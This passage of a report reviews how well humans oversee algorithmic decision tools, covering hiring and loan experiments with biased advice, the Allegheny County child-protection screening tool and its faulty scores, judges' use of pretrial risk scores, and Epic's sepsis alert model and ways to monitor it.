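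On paper, these overseers had much of what Article 14 requires, including a warning, an output they could interpret and the freedom to disregard it. They probably also understood the task better than most of their colleagues would have, because comprehension questions screened out about a third of those who started.

The applicants differed in several ways at once, so the researchers used regression to estimate how much each characteristic changed an applicant's chances when the others stayed the same. Just counting how many women got a job or loan would not have revealed discrimination. If gender made no difference, a woman would be chosen over an otherwise similar man half the time.

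### How often professionals followed the advice

Professionals who chose alone slightly favoured women, picking the woman over a similar man about 54% of the time. They also tended to favour people from their own country. The regression estimates imply that Germans picked an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italians picked each nationality about equally often.

Participants who received advice followed it only slightly more often than chance. Even when the overall grades were two steps apart, the widest gap in the experiment, they chose the applicant with the better grade about 55% of the time. They followed the fair system and the generic one at the same rate, although the researchers had predicted that they would follow the fair one more often.

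Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. Personnel specialists using the generic system hired people who solved 59.9 sums on average, while the applicants it recommended solved 64.8, a difference worth about 84 cents to the specialist. Bankers lost about 43 cents. With or without advice, the professionals' choices were no better than picking applicants at random. The systems' advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team did not test them on a separate set of applicants. Still, In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, reports that in other settings too, people working with an AI system rarely do better than the system alone.

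The professionals rejected fair advice as often as advice from the system that discriminated, so their low rate of following advice is not reassuring. In signal detection terms, they flagged a great many outputs but had almost no sensitivity to whether the system behind them was biased.

### What happened to gender and nationality bias

The professionals' own bias was small, so a small influence on each choice was enough to change the overall pattern. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. The generic system also moved choices towards men, but the team's publications differ on how far. According to the conference paper and the report's summary, it created a bias against women, but according to the report's detailed analysis, it reduced the existing bias against men. The change was clearest among male professionals, who slightly favoured women when they chose alone but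 favoured men when they had the generic advice.

Nationality bias was harder to remove. The generic system made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair system did not change the existing bias, so Germans who used it still favoured Germans. It could not have corrected them because it gave no grade for nationality, and users could still take nationality into account themselves.

Gaudeul and colleagues published the sizes of these shifts only as charts. They also describe the nationality effect as stronger among Italian professionals in one place and among Germans in another. The direction of the generic system's influence is therefore better established than its size or who was most susceptible to it.

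### The professionals' own preferences

Only 17% of the professionals said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was, even though 71% worked for a company with a diversity policy. Those who expressed a stronger preference for women or for Italians chose them more often, whichever system they had.

This allowed the team to test the economist T. A. Khan's worry that accurate and unbiased advice could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a manager will hire a woman only if she is at least two points better than the man, and the best woman is one point better. A manager with perfect information will always reject her, but one who has to guess will sometimes overestimate her lead and hire her. But Khan's effect did not appear in the experiment. Stated preferences affected choices about equally whether people used the fair system, the generic system or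 no system, which may be partly because they paid so little attention to the advice.

The European Commission also wanted to know whether people who discriminate with AI do so deliberately, because deliberate discrimination might call for restrictions and mistakes might call for training. The discrimination seems to be a mixture of both. Among professionals who chose alone, applicants from the other country still had a disadvantage of nearly four percentage points after the researchers accounted for stated preferences. The researchers interpret this remaining gap as unconscious bias, but the short questionnaire may have measured preferences imprecisely.

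Self-reports were a poor guide to both the fairness of the system and people's reliance on it. Despite the warning, users of the generic system rated it as fair as users of the fair system rated theirs. People who said they had relied on the advice were no more likely to have followed it. An employer may therefore learn very little about whether its overseers use a system critically by asking them.

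### Company interests and reasons to override

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with seven of them, all Italian. These were small groups of volunteers, so their comments illustrate how people reasoned but don't show how common each view is.

The interviewees generally sided with the company when its policy conflicted with their own idea of fairness. One German banker asked whether the system should take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". The payment rules contained the same conflict, because the discriminatory system was also more accurate. Sterz and colleagues' requirement that overseers have fitting intentions helps explain the problem, because an overseer who sees the job as serving the employer has little reason to reject advice that is unfair but profitable.

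Most of the reasons interviewees gave for overriding the system concerned information it lacked. One banker said employees at her company could depart from a recommendation with a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer and found them credible. Others wanted a CV or details of the applicant's housing. Many doubted that software could rate an interview. Their willingness to rely on software also depended on what was at stake. One would have accepted its help with a car loan but not a mortgage.

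They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Without it, "judging each case individually" can mean anything from noticing that a low income is temporary to preferring someone from one's own country. In separate workshops, AI experts and policymakers proposed that organisations review overrides for bias and monitor the final decisions, since testing the software alone would miss the effect of people's judgements.

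### The University of Washington experiment

An American experiment two years later found that people followed biased advice far more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Names and club memberships indicated that two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were equally well qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable.

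Everyone first chose without advice. In later rounds they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to represent an AI system. These were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased ones recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderately biased ones copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed those rates.

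People had to pick three of the four suitable candidates, so they always chose more from one group than the other. The table shows the estimated share of decisions in which most of the chosen candidates were white.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
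| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

All eight shifts from the "none" row under biased advice are statistically significant except the one for moderate bias against white candidates for low-paid jobs. People resisted severe bias a little, but when the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations.

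Even people who doubted the AI's advice were influenced by it. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates still made a white majority in well-paid jobs about 45 points less likely. Among those who said the advice was unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by an average of only 4 points when it matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. They may have recognised only the kind of discrimination they expected.

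### Why the two experiments differ

Chance would give 50% in both experiments, so the gap between 55% and roughly 90% is large. The most likely reason is that the Washington candidates were equally qualified. Someone who sees four equally good CVs has no obvious reason to reject a recommendation and can reasonably use it to break the tie. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had other grounds for choosing because they had just written down what they wanted.

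The advice also differed in form. In Washington a candidate was either recommended or not, while the European grades came with a list of six items that users could disagree with. Time pressure may have added to the effect, since users had to read five CVs in four minutes, which is much more reading than a short table.

The warning about discrimination, which only the European participants received, is a weaker explanation because they followed the fair system just as rarely as the generic one. Professional experience is not an obvious explanation either, because the Washington team found no sign that people with hiring experience resisted the advice better. Money should have encouraged the European professionals to follow the advice, since they would have earned more by doing so, but they saw no results during the experiment that could have taught them this.

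Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The Washington experiment is probably closer to the work of a recruiter who sorts hundreds of similar CVs in a morning, and the European one is closer to the work of a loan officer who has met the customer. People did not reliably remove the system's bias in either experiment.

### Attempts to improve overseers

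The Washington researchers also tested a brief intervention, an implicit association test, which half of the participants took before choosing candidates and the others took afterwards. Such tests, which many employers use in training, measure how quickly people link groups with ideas, in this case race with social status. Taking the test first shifted choices away from stereotypes by about 13 percentage points. For well-paid jobs, for example, those who took it first were more likely to favour Black and Hispanic candidates.

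The evidence is less firm than the University of Washington suggests in its press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), which says that bias "dropped 13%". The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, which differed between well-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect also did not clearly depend on which advice people had seen, so the test may have changed whom people preferred in general without making them better at spotting biased advice. People's scores did not predict their choices, and the researchers suggest that other reminders about stereotypes might work equally well.

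Explanations have a mixed record. Both European systems explained their grades, so the experiment could not measure what the explanations contributed. Because the explanations gave each characteristic a separate plus or minus, several interviewees concluded that the system merely added these up and that only a person could see how age, income and education interact. The underlying models could actually combine characteristics in complex ways, but the explanations simplified how they worked.

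Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced excessive reliance on AI and others in which the result depended on the type of explanation. One of these found that explanations helped more when the task was difficult. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and repeated use. An employer cannot reliably estimate from these results and the studies Green reviewed how many more errors its staff would catch if the software gave explanations.

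Learning to notice bias looks more promising. In a German experiment with 260 people, cited by Wilson and colleagues, participants relied less on hiring advice once they noticed that it was biased. But the European professionals had a written warning and a visible minus sign, and still followed biased advice as much as fair advice. Training would need to teach people that the bias exists and what to do about it.

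Neither large experiment gave people feedback on their past decisions, although interviewees asked for it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Workshop participants who worked in finance were especially keen on this. A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repays. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so feedback on hiring may be easier to give through seeded-error tests, where the organisation already knows the right answer.

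### Conditions that the experiments left out

The European professionals made 12 choices each and the Americans made four, which gave each person little chance to notice a pattern. Neither experiment could show whether overseers improve with practice or become careless after months of uneventful work. An employer would need about 1,100 choices between comparable men and women to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference as small as the European one for women (54% against 46%). The severe bias in the Washington experiment would show up in about a dozen choices, but finding small biases requires system monitoring.

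The stakes were also low. The European professionals earned an average of about €6 in personnel and €4.40 in banking from their choices, and the Washington participants received the same fee whatever they decided. A recruiter making a real hire may worry about a discrimination claim, a manager's targets or having to work with the person they hire, and these pressures could make overrides more or less common.

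Participants in the choice tasks had no colleagues to consult. Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, whose overrides Green cites as a success, worked with colleagues and had their own information about each family. The EDPS recommends that organisations give overseers enough time, training and decent working conditions, and not use them as scapegoats when a system fails. The experiments did not vary any of these factors.

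The European professionals also had no way to get the system changed. A banker who saw two minus signs beside the word "female" could choose the woman anyway, but would see the same minus signs for the next woman. In a real bank, the banker could report the grading to a manager or the provider, and a single report might protect more applicants than years of careful overrides. Neither experiment gave participants that option, so they cannot show how many would have used it.

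## Child-protection hotline staff and faulty risk scores in Allegheny County

Green's example of successful overrides is the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, hotline staff have used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports about children to investigate. For about the first year and a half, a technical fault made some of its scores wrong. The county disclosed the fault and shared its records, so researchers could study how trained staff responded to faulty scores in their everyday work instead of in an experiment.

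### From a phone call to a score

State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that a call screener first gathers information, assesses the risk and recommends whether to investigate. The screener then runs the tool and passes the report to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes.

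The first version of the tool used more than 100 factors from county databases, including earlier child-protection reports, jail bookings and mental health treatment. One statistical model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the chance of a new report within two years if it did not. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report.

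A removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label. A supervisor could still close the report without an investigation, but had to document the reason. The caseworkers who investigated families never saw the score.

### What staff did with wrong scores

The tool looked up each family's data while staff were still processing the report, and some of its database queries wrongly returned zero. A parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Judging from the county's later account, one likely cause is that programmers had directed some queries to the tables for finished records while the data was still in temporary tables.

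*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that staff saw with the scores that the tool should have displayed. Its data cover decisions from January 2015, well before the tool arrived, to December 2017. After reports that staff had no choice about were excluded, 11,802 reports with a displayed score remained. Most of those scores were correct or nearly correct, so the findings about errors rest on a minority of reports.

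Staff clearly paid some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% to 71%. An evaluation by Stanford University also found that more of the children the county investigated needed further help.

Hotline staff coped well with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated, and about 30% of the others. When a report should have had the mandatory label, staff were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

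Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They treated overestimated families differently only at the top of the scale, where they overrode 43% of the mandatory labels given by mistake and 34% of mandatory labels overall. The other 57% of mistaken labels still led to an investigation. The signal detection formula from earlier gives a sensitivity of about 0.25 for these labels, compared with about 0.8 for underestimated scores between 11 and 15.

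The results of the investigations suggest that staff were right to worry about the families whose risk the tool had underestimated. In the 11 to 15 range, investigators offered services to more than half of these families, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators hadn't seen the scores, so the tool could not have influenced them directly. There is no equivalent check on the reports that staff closed.

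The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), later repeated the analysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a regression that controlled for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. They again found that staff departed from wrong scores in most cases, but they also found slight automation bias where closing a report required a supervisor's approval.

These results do not show that staff recognised particular scores as wrong. Screeners who had already decided from the call and the family's records would investigate more of the families whose risk was underestimated without questioning the score. Recent evidence makes this plausible. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded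 those in the middle. When a score contradicted their judgement, they tended to attribute the difference to the algorithm's reliance on history and lack of context, and seldom changed their decision. This habit protects families when the tool malfunctions, but it also leads staff to ignore some scores that are correct and useful.

### Why staff could compensate

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions to see which ones mattered, but county staff helped them identify several likely explanations. The most important is that screeners had their own information. They had heard the caller and could find, in the county's databases, the earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero.

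Searching the records before seeing the score probably also helped screeners catch errors. In a county survey, more than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records again after a high score, in some cases because they had already done so. If they had seen the score first and looked further only when it seemed odd, they might have missed many more errors.

Supervisors also had real authority to override the tool. Over the life of the first version, they closed 39% of the reports with a mandatory label. Having to document each override may explain the slight automation bias in these cases, but it did not prevent overrides.

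Finally, staff had done the job before the tool arrived in August 2016, so they knew how to work without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether people hired later would cope as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared Allegheny screeners who faced similar reports and the same scores, and found that senior staff chose to investigate more often than junior and temporary staff. Senior staff may only have had a lower threshold for investigating, so this does not show whether they were better at spotting errors.

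The tool displayed no explanation for its scores. With a list of the inputs, screeners might have noticed the false zeros, but they might also have decided they didn't need to open the original records.

All of this depended on screeners having enough time. In late 2017, staff shortages and a rise in calls led them to sort reports into piles by apparent seriousness before checking the records or running the tool. Some reports in the "not serious" pile received a high score a week or two later. The county said it was lucky to find out, because frontline managers did not report the problem and it had no monitoring that would have revealed it.

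### Why the fault lasted

Staff who compensated for a wrong score may have protected one family, but the faulty queries remained for the next call. In surveys in September 2016 and February 2017, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they did so frequently. Some told a supervisor or the technology staff. The county corrected two problems with clients' identification numbers in November 2016, but wrong scores kept appearing until about December 2017.

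A complaint about one odd score is hard to interpret, because the query may have failed or the model may give more weight to a family's history than the screener would. Screeners often objected that the tool overlooked recent improvements in a family's life, an objection to the model's design that applies even when nothing is broken.

System monitoring could have separated the two. For example, a comparison with past data would have revealed any sudden jump in the proportion of parents with no earlier reports. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services similarly admitted that its initial quality checks were insufficient and that the tool should have detected unusual data automatically. The design also made faults slow to trace. Programmers had built about 1,000 variables, many nearly identical but each with its own script, so they had to correct the same mistake separately in every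 script it affected. By 2019 the county had given staff a way to report surprising scores through the tool, and it was developing automatic alerts.

These measures are forms of correction, but none of the lessons the county lists is about redress for families whose scores had been wrong, although the county had a way to find them. The corrected scores that researchers used also show which reports staff closed after seeing a score that was far too low, and those would have been the obvious ones to reopen.

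### Racial disparities and what to compare them with

Cheng and colleagues asked whether the staff or the tool alone would treat Black and white children more equally. They compared the staff's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They used corrected scores, so they were evaluating the tool as designed, without the fault.

In April 2022, after the researchers had finished the paper, the county told them that their data contained errors and gave them a better version. The table shows the results of the reanalysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

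| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held with the new data, since the original gaps were 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it. But the tool alone, which had originally seemed 4.5 points more accurate than staff, now seemed 2 points less accurate. The researchers concluded that they could not say which was better. An investigation can affect whether a child is later removed from home, so nobody knows what would have happened to a child if staff had made the opposite decision.

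The Associated Press reported the research that April in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, and emphasised that the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. The county published a rebuttal in May. Its older web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists the rebuttal alongside the researchers' response to inaccuracies in the article.

Researchers disagree mainly about which comparison to make. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the tool-only policy "purely theoretical" because the county never intended to let the tool decide alone. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020, and found that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by 19%. Among children with the same risk score,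 the gap fell by 46%. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had helped build the tool. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied a shorter period, found no significant change in disparities after the tool was introduced.

These findings are compatible. Staff using the tool treated the two groups more equally than the tool alone would have, and perhaps somewhat more equally than staff did before they had it. The comparison with the tool alone is useful for judging a proposal to replace the staff, but the before-and-after comparison is the better guide to whether the county should have adopted the tool.

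It is less clear that staff deliberately corrected a bias, because random disagreement with the tool would also narrow the gap. Reversing a random 30% of the tool's decisions would reduce a gap of 17.9 points to about 7, by pulling both groups' rates towards 50%. Staff disagreed with the tool-only policy for more than a third of children in the original data. The better evidence of deliberate correction comes from interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors, who described weighing a family's whole situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer if the children in one group face greater danger.

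In a randomised experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave child-protection workers access to a risk score for some reports but not others. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Workers who saw the score may have compared a low-risk Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### Judges who override risk scores

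Judges also have authority, experience and information that an algorithm lacks, but their overrides have a worse record. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in an American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. The researchers couldn't directly observe whether detention was necessary, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date or commit a crime outside. They developed statistical methods to deal with this and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

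The contrast with Allegheny County may be partly due to the type of error. The hotline's faulty scores contradicted records that staff could read. A judge who overrides a correctly calculated score has to predict a person's behaviour better than the algorithm does, which is much harder. The studies also define success differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly asked whether staff decisions agreed with the correct score, so they could not show that staff would have improved on a tool that was working properly.

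A natural experiment in Maryland, described by Fogliato and colleagues, is closer to the Allegheny case because it involved wrong recommendations, caused by people's mistakes in working out the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low. Hotline staff did the opposite, resisting low scores more successfully than high ones. Overseers may be better at catching errors in the direction they already worry about, though two cases are too few to establish this.

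In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people who have just been arrested. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). An analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that providing the score made little overall difference to judges' decisions. There were signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. It had no substantial effect on racial differences. The analysis also suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless a jurisdiction places great weight on preventing missed hearings and new crimes. If they were too severe, judges probably improved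 some decisions by overriding them in favour of release.

Recommendations had a larger effect on bail in Kentucky. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright also found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges did not follow the advice equally for both groups.

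Greater public scrutiny does not seem to make judges use algorithms better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed. A recent review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that these algorithms have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, and that researchers still know little about how responses vary between judges.

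### The tool since 2018

The county replaced the first version of the tool in November 2018. The second version no longer predicts new reports, which were less closely linked to serious harm and tended to overrepresent Black children. The county also removed public benefits data and most mental health records because the incoming data no longer matched the data used to build the model. It added the current allegation at the request of screeners.

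The new model is somewhat more accurate. Given one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, it ranks the removed child as higher risk about 76% of the time, compared with 70% for the original. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the model's target as a removal so clearly necessary for safety that a judge orders it within two years.

Critics have continued to question the tool's design. The American Civil Liberties Union argues in *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* that the tool contains policy choices, and reports that an alternative method it tested made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Screeners cannot settle questions about the design by overriding individual scores.

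In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still described the tool as supporting professional judgement without replacing it. But the studies of wrong scores cover 2016 and 2017, when many screeners had recently worked without the tool. Its second version introduced a default of closing any report that scores below 11 if every child is at least 12. Staff can override this default, but if queries wrongly returned zeros again, the tool could now recommend closing a report that needed an investigation.

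## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Staff at the Allegheny hotline looked at a score for every report they handled. Hospital software often runs in the background instead, and interrupts staff when a patient seems to be in danger. It is commonly used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell whether a patient is developing sepsis.

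In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it properly. Several conditions favoured quick adoption: by 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, medical guidelines strongly recommended screening for sepsis, and federal agencies judged hospitals partly on their sepsis rates. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals also commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

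### The test at Michigan Medicine

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, yet it missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have needed to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

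Researchers usually summarise such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

Most of the gap came from differences in how sepsis and its onset were defined. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whom staff already suspect have sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal one and discarded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

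Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. Outside tests of the model's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

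### A month on one ward

Suppose a ward admits 100 patients a month who resemble the average Michigan patient. About seven of them will develop sepsis. The model will flag 18 patients, two of whom have sepsis, and miss the other four or five cases. If the staff picked 18 patients at random, they would find one case on average.

If staff respond only to the first alert for each patient and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks would take about four and a half hours a month, which most wards could manage. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stays high can set off many more alerts.

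Staff also seldom learn anything new from the checks. In the Michigan data, the model caught 843 cases of sepsis, but 660 of those patients received antibiotics in time by the hospital's ordinary standards. An alert might have made a difference for the other 183, or one in every 38 patients flagged. On the imaginary ward, such a patient would appear about once every two months. Staff who have learned to expect false alarms may not check that patient carefully.

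### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, which combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing-based definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. To compare the sites fairly, they used the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of the cases it could score at each site.

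| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the first at every site. On the same visits, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Depending on the site, the new version typically gave its warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The researchers found no sign that it worked disproportionately badly for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity.

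The workload may have changed less. With the new version, a ward like Michigan's would still have to check about 19 of every 100 patients, and one like MetroHealth's about five. The 60% also overstates what the model can do. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless staff have a blood count result, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If those patients are counted, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

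A hospital cannot simply copy another hospital's threshold. A score of 35 was about right at MetroHealth, but Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch the same share of cases. All four sites had first trained the model on their own patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skipped this step.

Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for, say, eight hours after the first. This greatly reduces interruptions, but the remaining alerts are no more likely to be right. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest adding a quick bedside check by a nurse, much like the second look at flagged cases in the earlier example of a million decisions.

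Their study could not show whether the alerts save lives. Some encouraging evidence comes from a different system, TREWS. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Response times were not randomized, however, so staff may have responded faster to patients who were easier to save.

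The correction was slow to reach patients. In August 2025, almost three years after the new version came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one. Researchers did not publish a test of the new version at several health systems until February 2026.

### Finding out whether an alert was right

To monitor its own model, a hospital has to know which patients had the condition, and for some models this takes too long to find out. If software predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital learns about a fault at least a month late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as survival for five days, as an early sign of trouble. In radiology, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) proposes software that estimates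 the uncertainty in another program's prediction about a possible brain bleed, so that a radiologist gets a warning before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis.

The delay is shorter with sepsis, but the definition is a problem. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff took a sample to test for microbes and gave antibiotics. A patient whom everyone overlooked therefore doesn't count as a missed case. The definition can also count a false alarm as a correct prediction, if the alert prompts a doctor to order a test and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason.

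The researchers checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, and found no significant change. The ideal test would have been to run both versions silently before using either for alerts, but the hospitals already depended on alerts for patient care.

### When treatment hides a correct prediction

Successful treatment distorts the figures in the opposite direction. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops the predicted condition, the alert looks like a false alarm.

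In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will develop sepsis unless staff treat them early. A model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. The table shows what the hospital would record if staff ignored the alerts, if early treatment prevented half of the flagged cases, and if it prevented 80% of them. In the last column, the model has deteriorated and flags only 30 of the 100, and staff ignore the alerts.

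| | Good model, alerts ignored | Good model, half prevented | Good model, 80% prevented | Poor model, alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 60 | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Apparent hit rate | 60% | 43% | 23% | 30% |
| Alerts that appear correct | 30% | 15% | 6% | 15% |

The more cases of sepsis the good model helps to prevent, the less accurate its alerts appear. When treatment prevents half of the flagged cases, 15% of its alerts appear correct, the same share as for the poor model. A hospital that tracked only this figure might switch off a model that was preventing 30 cases of sepsis in every 1,000 patients.

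Patients without an alert are more informative. The good model misses 40 cases and the poor one misses 70, and treatment that follows an alert cannot change either number. Counting cases among patients without an alert is therefore a useful check, although the count could also rise because the hospital has begun admitting sicker people.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating the prevented cases and adding them back. Their correction is

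true share of correct alerts = observed share − (model's effect on the sepsis rate ÷ share of patients flagged).

In the example where treatment prevents half of the flagged cases, the model flags 20% of patients and lowers the sepsis rate from 10% to 7%, an effect of −3 percentage points. The formula gives 15% + (3% ÷ 20%) = 30%, which is correct.

Nobody can observe the effect of −3 points directly, so Ansari and colleagues calculate it from how many more patients receive treatment since the model was introduced and how much the treatment lowers their risk. If staff treat an extra 200 patients in every 1,000 and the treatment lowers those patients' average risk by 15 percentage points, 30 cases are prevented. In simulations, the method's estimates were close to the true figures, while the uncorrected share of correct alerts was about 65% too low when the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage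 points.

A hospital can get a wrong answer from this method if it misjudges how well the treatment works, and it cannot fully test that judgment. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it would need adapting for a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

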